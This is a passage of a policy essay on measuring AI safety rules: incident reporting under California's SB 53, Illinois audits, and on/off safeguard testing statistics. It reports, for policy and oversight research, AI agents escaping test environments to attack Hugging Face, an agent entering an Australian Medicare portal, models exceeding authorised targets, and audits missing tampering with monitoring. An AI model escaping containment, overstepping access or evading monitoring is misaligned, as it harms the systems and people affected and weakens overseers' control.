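Companies already track how much people use their products, so finding a denominator should be easier than choosing the right one. The Hugging Face attack arose in an internal test of hacking ability in which, as Mondaq explains, OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safety filters. Dividing that incident by the hours that customers spent with ChatGPT would be meaningless. A better denominator would be the number of similar test runs, counted separately from runs with all safeguards in place.

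SB 53's incident form records whether an event involved internal use, so officials can count those events separately. To calculate a rate for each group, they would also need to know the amount of internal use and customer use.

The choice of denominator also matters when the way agents are used changes. Suppose the average agent run in the example had doubled in length, from one hour to two. Total running time would have quadrupled, from 1 million hours to 4 million, and incidents per million hours would have fallen by 80%, from 100 to 20, compared with a 60% fall in incidents per run. Both figures are correct, but a company free to choose would be tempted to report the larger fall, so regulators should set the denominator before companies submit data.

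Incident counts based on news coverage rarely have a denominator. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that incidents in the OECD's monitor peaked at 435 a month at the start of 2026, but gives no figure for how much AI people were using.

### What each field would allow

The sparse incident form doesn't fit well with SB 53's purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes that purpose as mainly to generate evidence. Governments have to decide on AI rules before they know much about the risks, and the law is meant to produce the missing knowledge. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues trace this "trust but verify" approach to *The California Report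 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the law.

Singer and colleagues think that how California triages information about incidents is one of the design choices that will shape its approach for years. One of the writers has since moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in those choices.

The ten fields below would make the reports much more useful for judging a rule. The last column compares them with the minimum SB 53 requires in an incident report. Cal OES could presumably ask for more, and a company could volunteer some of the extra information in its description.

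| Field | What a researcher could infer | In SB 53's minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement concerned | Which duty the event bears on | Partly: the reasons it qualifies |
| Model version | Whether incidents stop after an update | No |
| Dates of occurrence, detection and report | Whether the event preceded the rule, and how long detection and reporting took | One date |
| How the company detected it | Whether its own monitoring works, and how much it may be missing | No |
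| Severity | Whether incidents are becoming less harmful | Partly: the description |
| Near misses | How often safeguards hold | No |
| Denominator | Whether the rate changed, as well as the count | No |
| Safeguard in force | Whether a required safeguard was missing, switched off or defeated | No |
| Action taken | Whether the report led to a change | No |
| Practice before the rule | Whether the company was already doing what the rule requires | No |

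Companies would have to file near misses and the denominator as regular totals, perhaps every quarter alongside the summaries of risk from internal use, because neither fits in a report on a single incident.

Near misses are valuable mainly because they are more common than serious incidents. Even complete counts of serious incidents vary by chance. If the underlying rate stayed the same and incidents happened independently, the yearly counts for two years with 180 incidents in total would differ by 20 or more about one time in six. The fall from 100 to 80 in the earlier example could therefore easily be due to chance.

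Near misses can also show a change that incident counts don't. Suppose agents try to leave their test environments 500 times in one year and safeguards stop 490 attempts. The next year, agents try 1,000 times and safeguards stop 990. Ten attempts succeed each year, but the success rate halves from 2% to 1%. This comparison only works if companies record what stopped each attempt, because an attempt that failed through the agent's own incompetence isn't evidence that the safeguards work.

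What a company did before a rule took effect is the easiest field to lose, because companies can't always reconstruct it later. In November 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute (2025) looked for companies' arrangements for reporting serious incidents. It found no information on such a framework at OpenAI, but it found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an agreement to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Details of how they used the agreement were unclear. These findings are a helpful baseline, but a company may have had procedures that it never published. A regulator could find out by asking each company, in its first filing, what it did in the year before the duty began.

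### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, and notification was given in September. A form with only one date is inadequate because company reports need to show when an incident happened, when it was discovered and when notification was given.

If the form recorded only June, a researcher would not know that the access had gone unnoticed for a month or more. Recording only the month of each event would also be too coarse, because discovery could have come anywhere from 32 to 91 days after the access, and notification anywhere from one to 60 days after discovery. A company with a 15-day limit like California's could have met it comfortably or missed it by six weeks.

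The dates also determine whether an incident is counted before or after a rule took effect, and only the date of occurrence puts it in the right period. If a duty to monitor agents had started on 1 July, a researcher who sorted incidents by date of notification would count this one against the new duty, although the agent got in before the duty existed. Sorting by date of discovery could be even more misleading, because the monitoring might have uncovered the incident.

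Delays of this length make recent months look safer than they were. A count of June's incidents made in early August might have missed this one. Researchers should wait before comparing the latest quarter with earlier ones, or use past delays to estimate how many incidents have yet to be reported.

The other fields would show how well the safeguards worked. If OpenAI found the access by searching old logs, its monitoring worked late, but if an Australian official noticed it, the monitoring may not have worked at all. Severity depends on whether the agent reached patients' records or only an empty account page, and whether it changed anything. Knowing the model version would let OpenAI check whether the same model behaved similarly elsewhere. The report would also need to state whether the agent broke through a restriction or OpenAI had given it open internet access, because each fault needs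 a different remedy.

No single organisation is likely to know all of this. OpenAI would have the agent's logs, while the portal's operator would know what information was exposed. Similarly, Mondaq reports that Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the intrusion when it announced it on 16 July. OpenAI, which said it had learned of the problem only from that announcement, disclosed five days later that the agents were its own. A shared case number would let officials match the developer's report to the victim's.

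Even "detection" can be ambiguous. Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the Hugging Face attack. If that is true, an automated system may have recorded the escape well before any employee understood it. A good form would have fields for both times, because the gap between them shows whether anyone was acting on the alerts.

California would probably not have received a report about the Medicare portal either, because unauthorised access to a website does not by itself meet SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

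### Objections to asking for more

Reports with more fields take more staff time to complete. If a thorough incident report takes 40 hours, the 48 reports in the earlier example would take 1,920 hours, about a year's work for one person, which a company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford. Writing up 5,000 near misses in the same way would take 200,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 people. Regulators can avoid this by asking for full reports on serious events and automatically generated totals for near misses. The burden would be heavier for smaller frontier developers, which have to report incidents regardless of their revenue.

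Duplicate reporting is probably a bigger nuisance for companies than long reports. A company may have to report the same event to California within 15 days, to New York within 72 hours and to the EU on another timetable, using three different definitions. Common definitions and a single form would save work and make the data comparable.

SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's, and companies that follow it then count as complying with California's rule. But the federal standard doesn't have to require that any reports go to California. If large companies switched to it, California's incident count could fall sharply even if no incidents had been prevented.

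Speed can also conflict with detail. The November recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Faster notice could help officials contain an attack, but after two days a company may not know the cause or the damage. SB 53 lets companies amend a report when they learn more but doesn't require them to. A brief early notice followed by a compulsory full report would serve researchers better.

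Companies have a stronger case on trade secrets. The number of agent runs could reveal how fast a business is growing, and a detailed account of a safeguard could help a competitor copy it. Confidential filing would address most of these concerns, and rates can be published without revealing the underlying volumes. Outside researchers would still need a way to study the individual records. Vetted researchers could, for example, work with them on a secure government system and publish only aggregate results. This might require a change in the law for the summaries of risk from internal use, because Cal OES must restrict those to personnel with a specific need to know.

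Confidentiality also solves much of the security problem, but not all of it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a tool for installing software. Publishing the details before the flaw was fixed would have helped other attackers, so it is sensible to delay publication until after a fix. A large collection of such reports would also attract hackers, which is a reason to leave out technical details not needed for measurement.

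The most difficult objection to reporting duties is that they give companies a reason to look less hard for incidents. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer can avoid the duty by not looking. Lawyers may also notice that Bonta's lawsuit concerns an event that OpenAI disclosed itself. OpenAI complained to CBS News that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents involving Google, Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. If the most open company is the first to be sued, the others may well become more careful about what they write down.

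Protecting good-faith reports would reduce this incentive. SB 53 already excuses a false statement about risk if the company made it honestly and reasonably, but it doesn't stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it. Legislators could bar penalties based only on the report while leaving companies liable for what investigators establish from other evidence. Full immunity would go too far, since a negligent company could then escape punishment by reporting promptly.

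Whistleblowers make it riskier for a company to hide an incident. SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, though other labour laws protect staff more generally. The November recommendations would extend the special protections to contractors and former employees, who may have seen as much and have less to fear from the company.

OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring addresses the incentive more directly, because a company could no longer avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Each company should also state what share of its runs it monitored. A company that monitored 30% of its runs and found three incidents may be no safer than one of the same size that monitored 90% and found nine.

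## What would audits need to record?

A company's reports on itself depend on what its staff looked for and what its lawyers let them write down. An audit can partly correct for this, because an outsider checks the company's practices or claims against stated criteria. But passing an audit can mean that a required document exists, that staff followed its procedures over some period, or that those procedures made a disaster less likely. Auditors can confirm the first two from company records, but anyone judging a safety law mostly wants to know whether the procedures reduced the risk.

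### One filter, three questions

Suppose a developer's framework describes a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The framework says that staff will test the filter before every release, and that the company won't release a model if more than 5% of harmful requests get through.

An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that this document exists and covers what the law requires. Checking whether the company followed the procedure takes longer. The auditor asks for the records of the year's eight releases. Each has a signed test report showing that between 1% and 4% of requests got through, so the company has kept its promise.

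But all eight tests used the same 1,000 requests, and engineers had adjusted the filter until it caught nearly all of them. Outside testers now write new requests in the indirect language that a real attacker might use. With the filter on, 40% of these succeed, compared with 44% when it is off and the model has to refuse requests by itself. The filter therefore stops only about one in eleven of the requests that would otherwise have succeeded, so it barely reduces the risk, even though the company did everything its framework required.

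Conversely, a company that lost half its test reports would fail on procedure even if its filter was excellent. A single overall verdict would hide both cases, so a researcher needs a separate answer to each question.

### What Illinois will ask its auditors

Illinois's yearly audits will probably cover only a handful of companies, according to the National Law Review. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act requires the auditor to judge whether the company has "substantially complied" with one section of the law, which covers the frontier AI framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements about risk.

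An auditor would check whether the company followed its own procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, because the framework must describe those procedures. The audit doesn't have to cover whether the company told the state about every incident within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section of the law, and nobody else has to check. Such a check would be useful, because an auditor with access to internal logs could estimate how many incidents go unreported much better than outsiders can.

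The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. It must set out the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

These contents fully answer the question about documents, and they answer the question about procedures as well as the auditor's sampling allows. They don't answer the question about risk. The framework must say how the company uses third parties to assess whether its mitigations work, so an auditor can check that these assessments took place. But a company with the filter described above would have substantially complied.

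Under the act's independence rules, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result. The company still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. The act doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client or how soon its staff can take a job there, though the audit report must list the personnel involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

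Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect secrets, the company may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

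The enrolled text gives officials access to reports only "with redactions", even on request, although the National Law Review states that full reports go to the state. The company must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. An investigator might obtain that copy later, and the act provides for this by exempting any unredacted copy held by the state from freedom of information requests.

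### How sure is the auditor?

The act doesn't say how deep an audit must go. One auditor could find substantial compliance after three weeks of reading and another after six months of testing, and their conclusions might be worded identically. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible:

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | Could detect | Could miss |
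|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Use of the model with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
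| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

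Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with significant investment. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or might audit them, so they stand to gain if demand for audits grows, but they are among the few people who know what access such work needs.

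An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is, but not which question the auditor asked. The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion, that a three-week test found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability, concerns risk. One of its examples for AAL-2 is that the company followed its release procedure. A researcher who saw only "AAL-2" on a certificate might assume that the company was safer than one with AAL-1, even though the two audits had examined different things.

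Cost could lead companies to choose shallow audits. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, such as not having an audit, and an AAL-2 audit costs about the same. Companies are unlikely to skip the audit, because they would risk bad publicity and higher fines for later violations, but they have little financial reason to buy a deeper audit than the law requires.

Deeper access can reveal problems that a document review would miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a method in which evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee, usually while working in the company's offices. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used this method to examine how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. These findings concern whether a safeguard works. To show that the assessment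 reduced risk, someone would also have to record that Anthropic fixed the vulnerabilities and that the fixes held.

### What belongs in the audit file

Later researchers will want to compare companies and years, so they need more than a verdict. Here is how part of an audit file might look for a later, less successful year of the filter in the earlier example:

| Item | Example entry | Does Illinois require it in the report? |
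|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Framework version 3: test before every release; at most 5% of harmful requests get through | Partly, as methodology |
| Sampling method | Four of eight releases, which the auditor drew at random | Probably, as methodology |
| Evidence seen | Test logs and version history for the four releases; six interviews | Only the "nature" of the information |
| Evidence refused | The requests used in one test; the company cited security | No |
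| Exceptions | One release went ahead with 8% getting through | Yes, if material |
| Remedy and deadline | Retrain the filter by 30 June | A recommendation, but no deadline |
| Re-test | 12 July, new requests, released version: 3% got through | No |

The criteria matter because companies write their own frameworks. If this company raised its limit from 5% to 10%, the release with a measured rate of 8% would no longer be an exception, and the company's record would improve even though the filter had not changed. The file should therefore record the measured rate as well as whether the company passed.

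How much a clean audit result means depends on how many tests the auditor checks and who chooses them. Suppose a company had to carry out 400 tests in a year, and the auditor checks 30 of them at random and finds none missing. If staff had skipped 36 of the 400, a random sample of 30 would still include none of the skipped tests about one time in 20. If the company chose the 30 tests itself, the result would mean very little.

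Audits would need to record the sample size along with the number of exceptions, just as incident counts need a denominator. Three exceptions in a sample of 30 is a rate of 10%, while six in a sample of 120 is 5%.

Audits would need to record each refusal of access and the reason for it. Refusals are easy to leave out because a report naturally describes what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company withholds evidence without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards provide. A record of refusals would also let researchers check whether a company had become less open from one year to the next.

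A re-test is useful only if the file records exactly what the auditor tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could not verify whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective. A file that recorded only that the institute had tested GPT-5.5 would be misleading. OpenAI argues that the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the test was designed to examine, and notes that the software around a model, such as the tools it can use, can change the results considerably.

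Auditors also differ in strictness, as the conflicting reviews of New York City's bias audits showed. If a frontier developer changed auditors and its exceptions rose from two to eight, a researcher couldn't tell whether the company's compliance had worsened or the new auditor was stricter. The new auditor could re-examine a few of the previous year's cases to find out, if someone had kept the evidence. Illinois makes the company keep the report but doesn't require anyone to keep the auditor's working papers, and the company can limit what the auditor writes down. Keeping a sealed copy of the evidence on the company's premises would preserve the record while protecting the company's secrets.

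### 154 findings without a public fix

Outside evaluators have published findings about frontier models for years, so researchers can study what companies did about them. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

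The researchers narrowed these down to 211 findings they classified as adverse, meaning that each rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

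A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding. These criteria are a sensible test of whether outsiders can verify that evaluations lead to fixes, but a poor test of whether companies fix problems, because they exclude any fix a company made without publicly saying what prompted it.

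A company could act on a finding without meeting this definition, for ordinary reasons. It might fix a flaw quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or replace the model with one that doesn't have the flaw. It might already have known about the problem and see no reason to credit anyone else. Companies had also had little time to make and document fixes for findings from the summer of 2026. If all 25 documented responses were real, the share of significant findings that companies acted on could be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

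The 25 documented responses don't prove that risk fell either, since a new safeguard may not work. Deciding whether a response is proportionate also takes judgement, and other researchers might set a different threshold. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. I think the 86% is best read as a measure of how little the public can check.

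The researchers also found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that just one of these cases involved binding action.

An auditor could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking a company what its staff did about each published finding on its models and checking the answers against engineering records. Even if the company redacted the details, it could publish how many findings it had fixed, rejected or left open.

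### Who pays the auditor?

Audit records are useful only if auditors are willing to report bad results. The best evidence on how to encourage this comes from a two-year experiment on industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants, mostly textile factories, and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

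Gujarat already had tougher rules for auditors than Illinois will have. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

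The researchers randomly placed about half the plants in a new system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The improvement held when the researchers compared the work of firms that audited under both systems at once. This suggests that the change in incentives helped, not just better auditors joining the new system.

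A separate survey, about six months after the last audits, also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers measured pollution directly instead of inferring it from the audits. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut emissions because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and more honest audits might have achieved little without that threat.

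The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce each other. For example, repeat measurements would deter false reports less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

### Few auditors and few clients

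Forty-two audit firms took part in the Gujarat experiment in its first year, and each audit team could take up to 15 plants. The market for frontier AI audits will be much smaller. An auditor with two developers as clients could lose half its audit income if one left, so it may be under more pressure to please each client than the Gujarat auditors were.

Central payment is the easiest to apply to AI audits. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the act. Legislators could add audit fees to that charge and have the state pay the auditors, so that auditors would no longer depend directly on the company for money. Brundage and colleagues propose that AAL-3 require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

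Randomly assigning auditors would still stop a company from shopping for a lenient one, but it would work less well with three qualified auditors and five developers, because excluding auditors with conflicts of interest might leave only one candidate. Auditors might also hope for other work from the same few companies. Multi-year assignments, with limits on later jobs at the audited company, would partly address this.

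Repeat checks are valuable in any market but harder to do for AI. An engineer in Gujarat could return to the same outlet pipe with the same kind of instrument. An AI developer may have changed its model or filter within ten days, so it would have to preserve the tested version for a second team to check. That team would need to be independent of the first, which is difficult if the only two qualified firms check each other's work every year. A government institute could do the checking instead.

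Paying auditors for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with theirs. Such an answer can be established for facts, such as how many requests got past a filter on a given day, but this is much harder for judgements, such as whether senior staff have enough authority over safety.

### Capture and narrow scope

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Later in September 2026, executives of six companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is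 safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and NPR found that evaluators face conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power with the companies they assess.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, has warned about capture, in which regulated companies come to control their overseers. It has also warned about "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from competitors, as Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports. A standards body run by the largest developers could create both problems, because those developers might write criteria that they already meet and that a newcomer would struggle to afford.

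The Illinois audit requirement does little to protect large developers from competition, because it applies only to them and they can easily afford a $1 million audit. Industry capture is a more serious concern. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The government would have final approval of its standards. This would help, but the new body would need experts from the same small group of companies and evaluators.

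CDT's other concern is that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. The Illinois audit has this limit too. A developer whose model treated job applicants unfairly could pass every audit, because the framework deals only with catastrophes. Separate laws might handle such harms, as Colorado tried to do in 2024 with an act on AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Brundage and colleagues prefer a wider audit that would also cover unreliable behaviour, theft of user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. But a wider audit would cost more, and an auditor with a fixed budget would have less time for each risk.

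Miranda Bogen, who founded CDT's AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. The Gujarat results are consistent with this, since the plants there faced a regulator willing to punish them. In Illinois, the attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and an auditor's report could supply the evidence. But if a filter is weak and still meets the framework's terms, the auditor can only recommend a better one. Legislators could require the company to answer each recommendation in writing within a set period, such as 60 days, and require the next year's auditor to re-test any fixes the company claims to have made.

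## What evaluation data would show whether a required safeguard works?

To measure a safeguard's effect, evaluators need to run the same model on the same tasks with the safeguard on and off. An auditor re-testing a filter, for example, needs to know how much it blocks beyond what the model would refuse anyway. Published test results seldom show this because most measure capability (what a model can do), whereas a safeguard should change what people get from the model or what the model does unsupervised.

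### Last year's model and this year's

An excellent filter against requests for chemical weapons would probably not change a model's score on a chemistry exam, because ordinary exam questions contain nothing to block. A higher score the next year would mean that the model knows more chemistry, and a lower one might only mean that the company had released a smaller, cheaper model.

Measuring how often harmful requests succeed is better, but a comparison between two years still mixes the safeguard with the change of model. Suppose a rule requires a filter from January, and the company releases a more capable model the same month:

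| Harmful requests that succeed | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 10% | 5% |
| This year's model | 24% | 12% |

The filter halves the success rate of either model, but last year's model had no filter, so the public sees a rise from 10% to 12% and may conclude that the filter failed. If the new model had been better at refusing on its own, a useless filter could have seemed highly effective.

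After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The two models were trained differently, so we can't tell from these figures what any particular safeguard contributes. Testing Sol with its production safeguards on would help isolate their effect. The 0% is also hard to interpret without the number of trials. If there were 50, a true rate of up to about 6% would still be compatible with seeing no failures.

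### Thirty successes against fifteen

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get harmful help from a model with its filter off, and 300 with it on. Thirty succeed without the filter (10%) and 15 succeed with it (5%), so the difference is 5 percentage points. Its standard error is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 300 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference. More trials narrow it, but slowly:

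| Attempts in each condition | Successes, filter off | Successes, filter on | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 points | −2.3 to 12.3 |
| 300 | 30 | 15 | 5 points | 0.8 to 9.2 |
| 1,200 | 120 | 60 | 5 points | 2.9 to 7.1 |

With 300 attempts, the testers have reasonable evidence that the filter has some effect, but it could be stopping anywhere from almost none to almost all of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If they make only 100 attempts, they can't rule out that it has no effect.

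A filter may still work even if the interval for its effect includes zero. If the true rates were 10% without the filter and 5% with it, the interval would include zero nearly three times in four with 100 attempts in each condition, and about one time in three with 300. A regulator who required a statistically significant result from a small test would therefore reject many filters that work.

The testers should also send harmless requests. A filter that blocked everything would reduce the harmful successes to zero, and the testers would detect the problem only by checking whether harmless requests get through.

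Evaluators also have to decide whether attackers may change their requests in response to the filter. Sending identical requests with and without the filter isolates its effect on those requests, but real attackers would notice the filter and reword theirs. A second experiment could give two similar teams the same number of hours to attack the model, one with the filter on and one with it off. If the filter halves successful attacks in the first experiment but barely reduces them in the second, it probably stops careless users but not determined ones.

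Testers can easily switch off a safeguard that is a separate program reading requests and answers. Refusal training changes the model itself, so testers need a second version without it, and the two versions may differ in other ways. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that in two chemical and biological tests from OpenAI's report on its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. They suggest that training a model to stop refusing may also make it worse at the task, in which case the test with safeguards off understates the danger.

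### When 300 attempts are worth 107

These intervals assume that the result of one attempt tells you nothing about the next. Suppose instead that the 300 attempts in each condition came from 30 requests, each sent ten times. A request that gets through once will probably get through again, so the tenth repeat adds little. A standard correction is:

effective number of attempts = attempts ÷ (1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation)

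The correlation ranges from 0, if the results of repeating a request are no more alike than those of any other two attempts, to 1, if repeats always give the same result. At 0.2, the 300 attempts provide as much information as 300 ÷ 2.8, or about 107, independent attempts. The interval widens to between −2.0 and 12.0, which again includes zero. Thirty rewordings of one trick cause the same problem, but readers are less likely to notice it because the requests look different.

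Testers can estimate a filter's effect more precisely by using the same requests with the filter on and off. Suppose they send 300 unrelated requests under each condition, and 30 succeed with the filter off. With it on, 15 of those 30 still succeed and no others do, so the filter has stopped 15 attacks. A calculation for paired results gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points for the drop in the success rate, compared with 0.8 to 9.2 if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Readers can do the paired calculation only if the testers publish the result for each request, or at least how many requests succeeded in both conditions, in only one of them, or in neither.

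Repeating the same test requests makes the estimate for those particular requests more precise. NIST, the American standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. A regulator usually wants generalized accuracy, because attackers write their own requests. NIST's report AI 800-3 uses 22 language models and three benchmarks to demonstrate statistical models that estimate generalized accuracy and identify where the variation comes from.

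### What a test report has to state

Someone who wants to interpret or repeat an on/off test needs at least the following, along with a description of the safeguard itself.

| Item | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The company changes the model, and readers credit the safeguard |
| Task set | The requests are few, related or unlike real attacks |
| Tools and settings | The model has web search in one condition and not in the other |
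| Effort spent on drawing out the model's abilities | Testers attack the unprotected model for 100 hours and the protected one for two |
| Number of trials | Nobody can tell 5% of 20 from 5% of 2,000 |
| Scoring rule | A vague or partly wrong answer counts as a success in one test and a failure in another |
| Uncertainty | Readers take a chance difference for an effect |
| Human baseline | The "harmful help" is something a novice could find with a search engine |
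| Who ran the test | Readers don't know who had an interest in the result |

STREAM, a reporting standard, covers most of this list. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies to develop its 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. A report gets full, half or no credit for each. To get half credit on safeguards, a report must state which ones were active and whether testers tried to get around them. Full credit also requires describing how rigorous those attempts were, for instance in hours spent. A company can withhold dangerous details if an independent body, such as a government institute, sees them and confirms what the report says. STREAM's summary checklist has no separate question about who ran the test.

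In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models with and without safeguards. One criterion covers reporting results under different conditions, such as different levels of safeguards, but a company can earn full credit by saying it ran no such tests and explaining why. STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, so a clear account of a badly designed test can score well. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

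Reed and two colleagues (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM and before SB 53 took effect, so they are a useful baseline for judging whether reporting has improved since.

Later standards are broader but no closer to testing safeguards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide in January 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, built on that draft. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives sound advice on choosing benchmarks and drawing out a model's abilities, but it explicitly leaves out safeguard tests, tests of AI agents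 and the interpretation of results, all of which an evaluator of a safeguard rule needs.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer. In its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods that match those potential misusers could use.

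Current reports fall well short of any of these standards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. Some of the data come from scraped leaderboards, which may omit details given in the original reports, so those reports may be more complete than these figures suggest.

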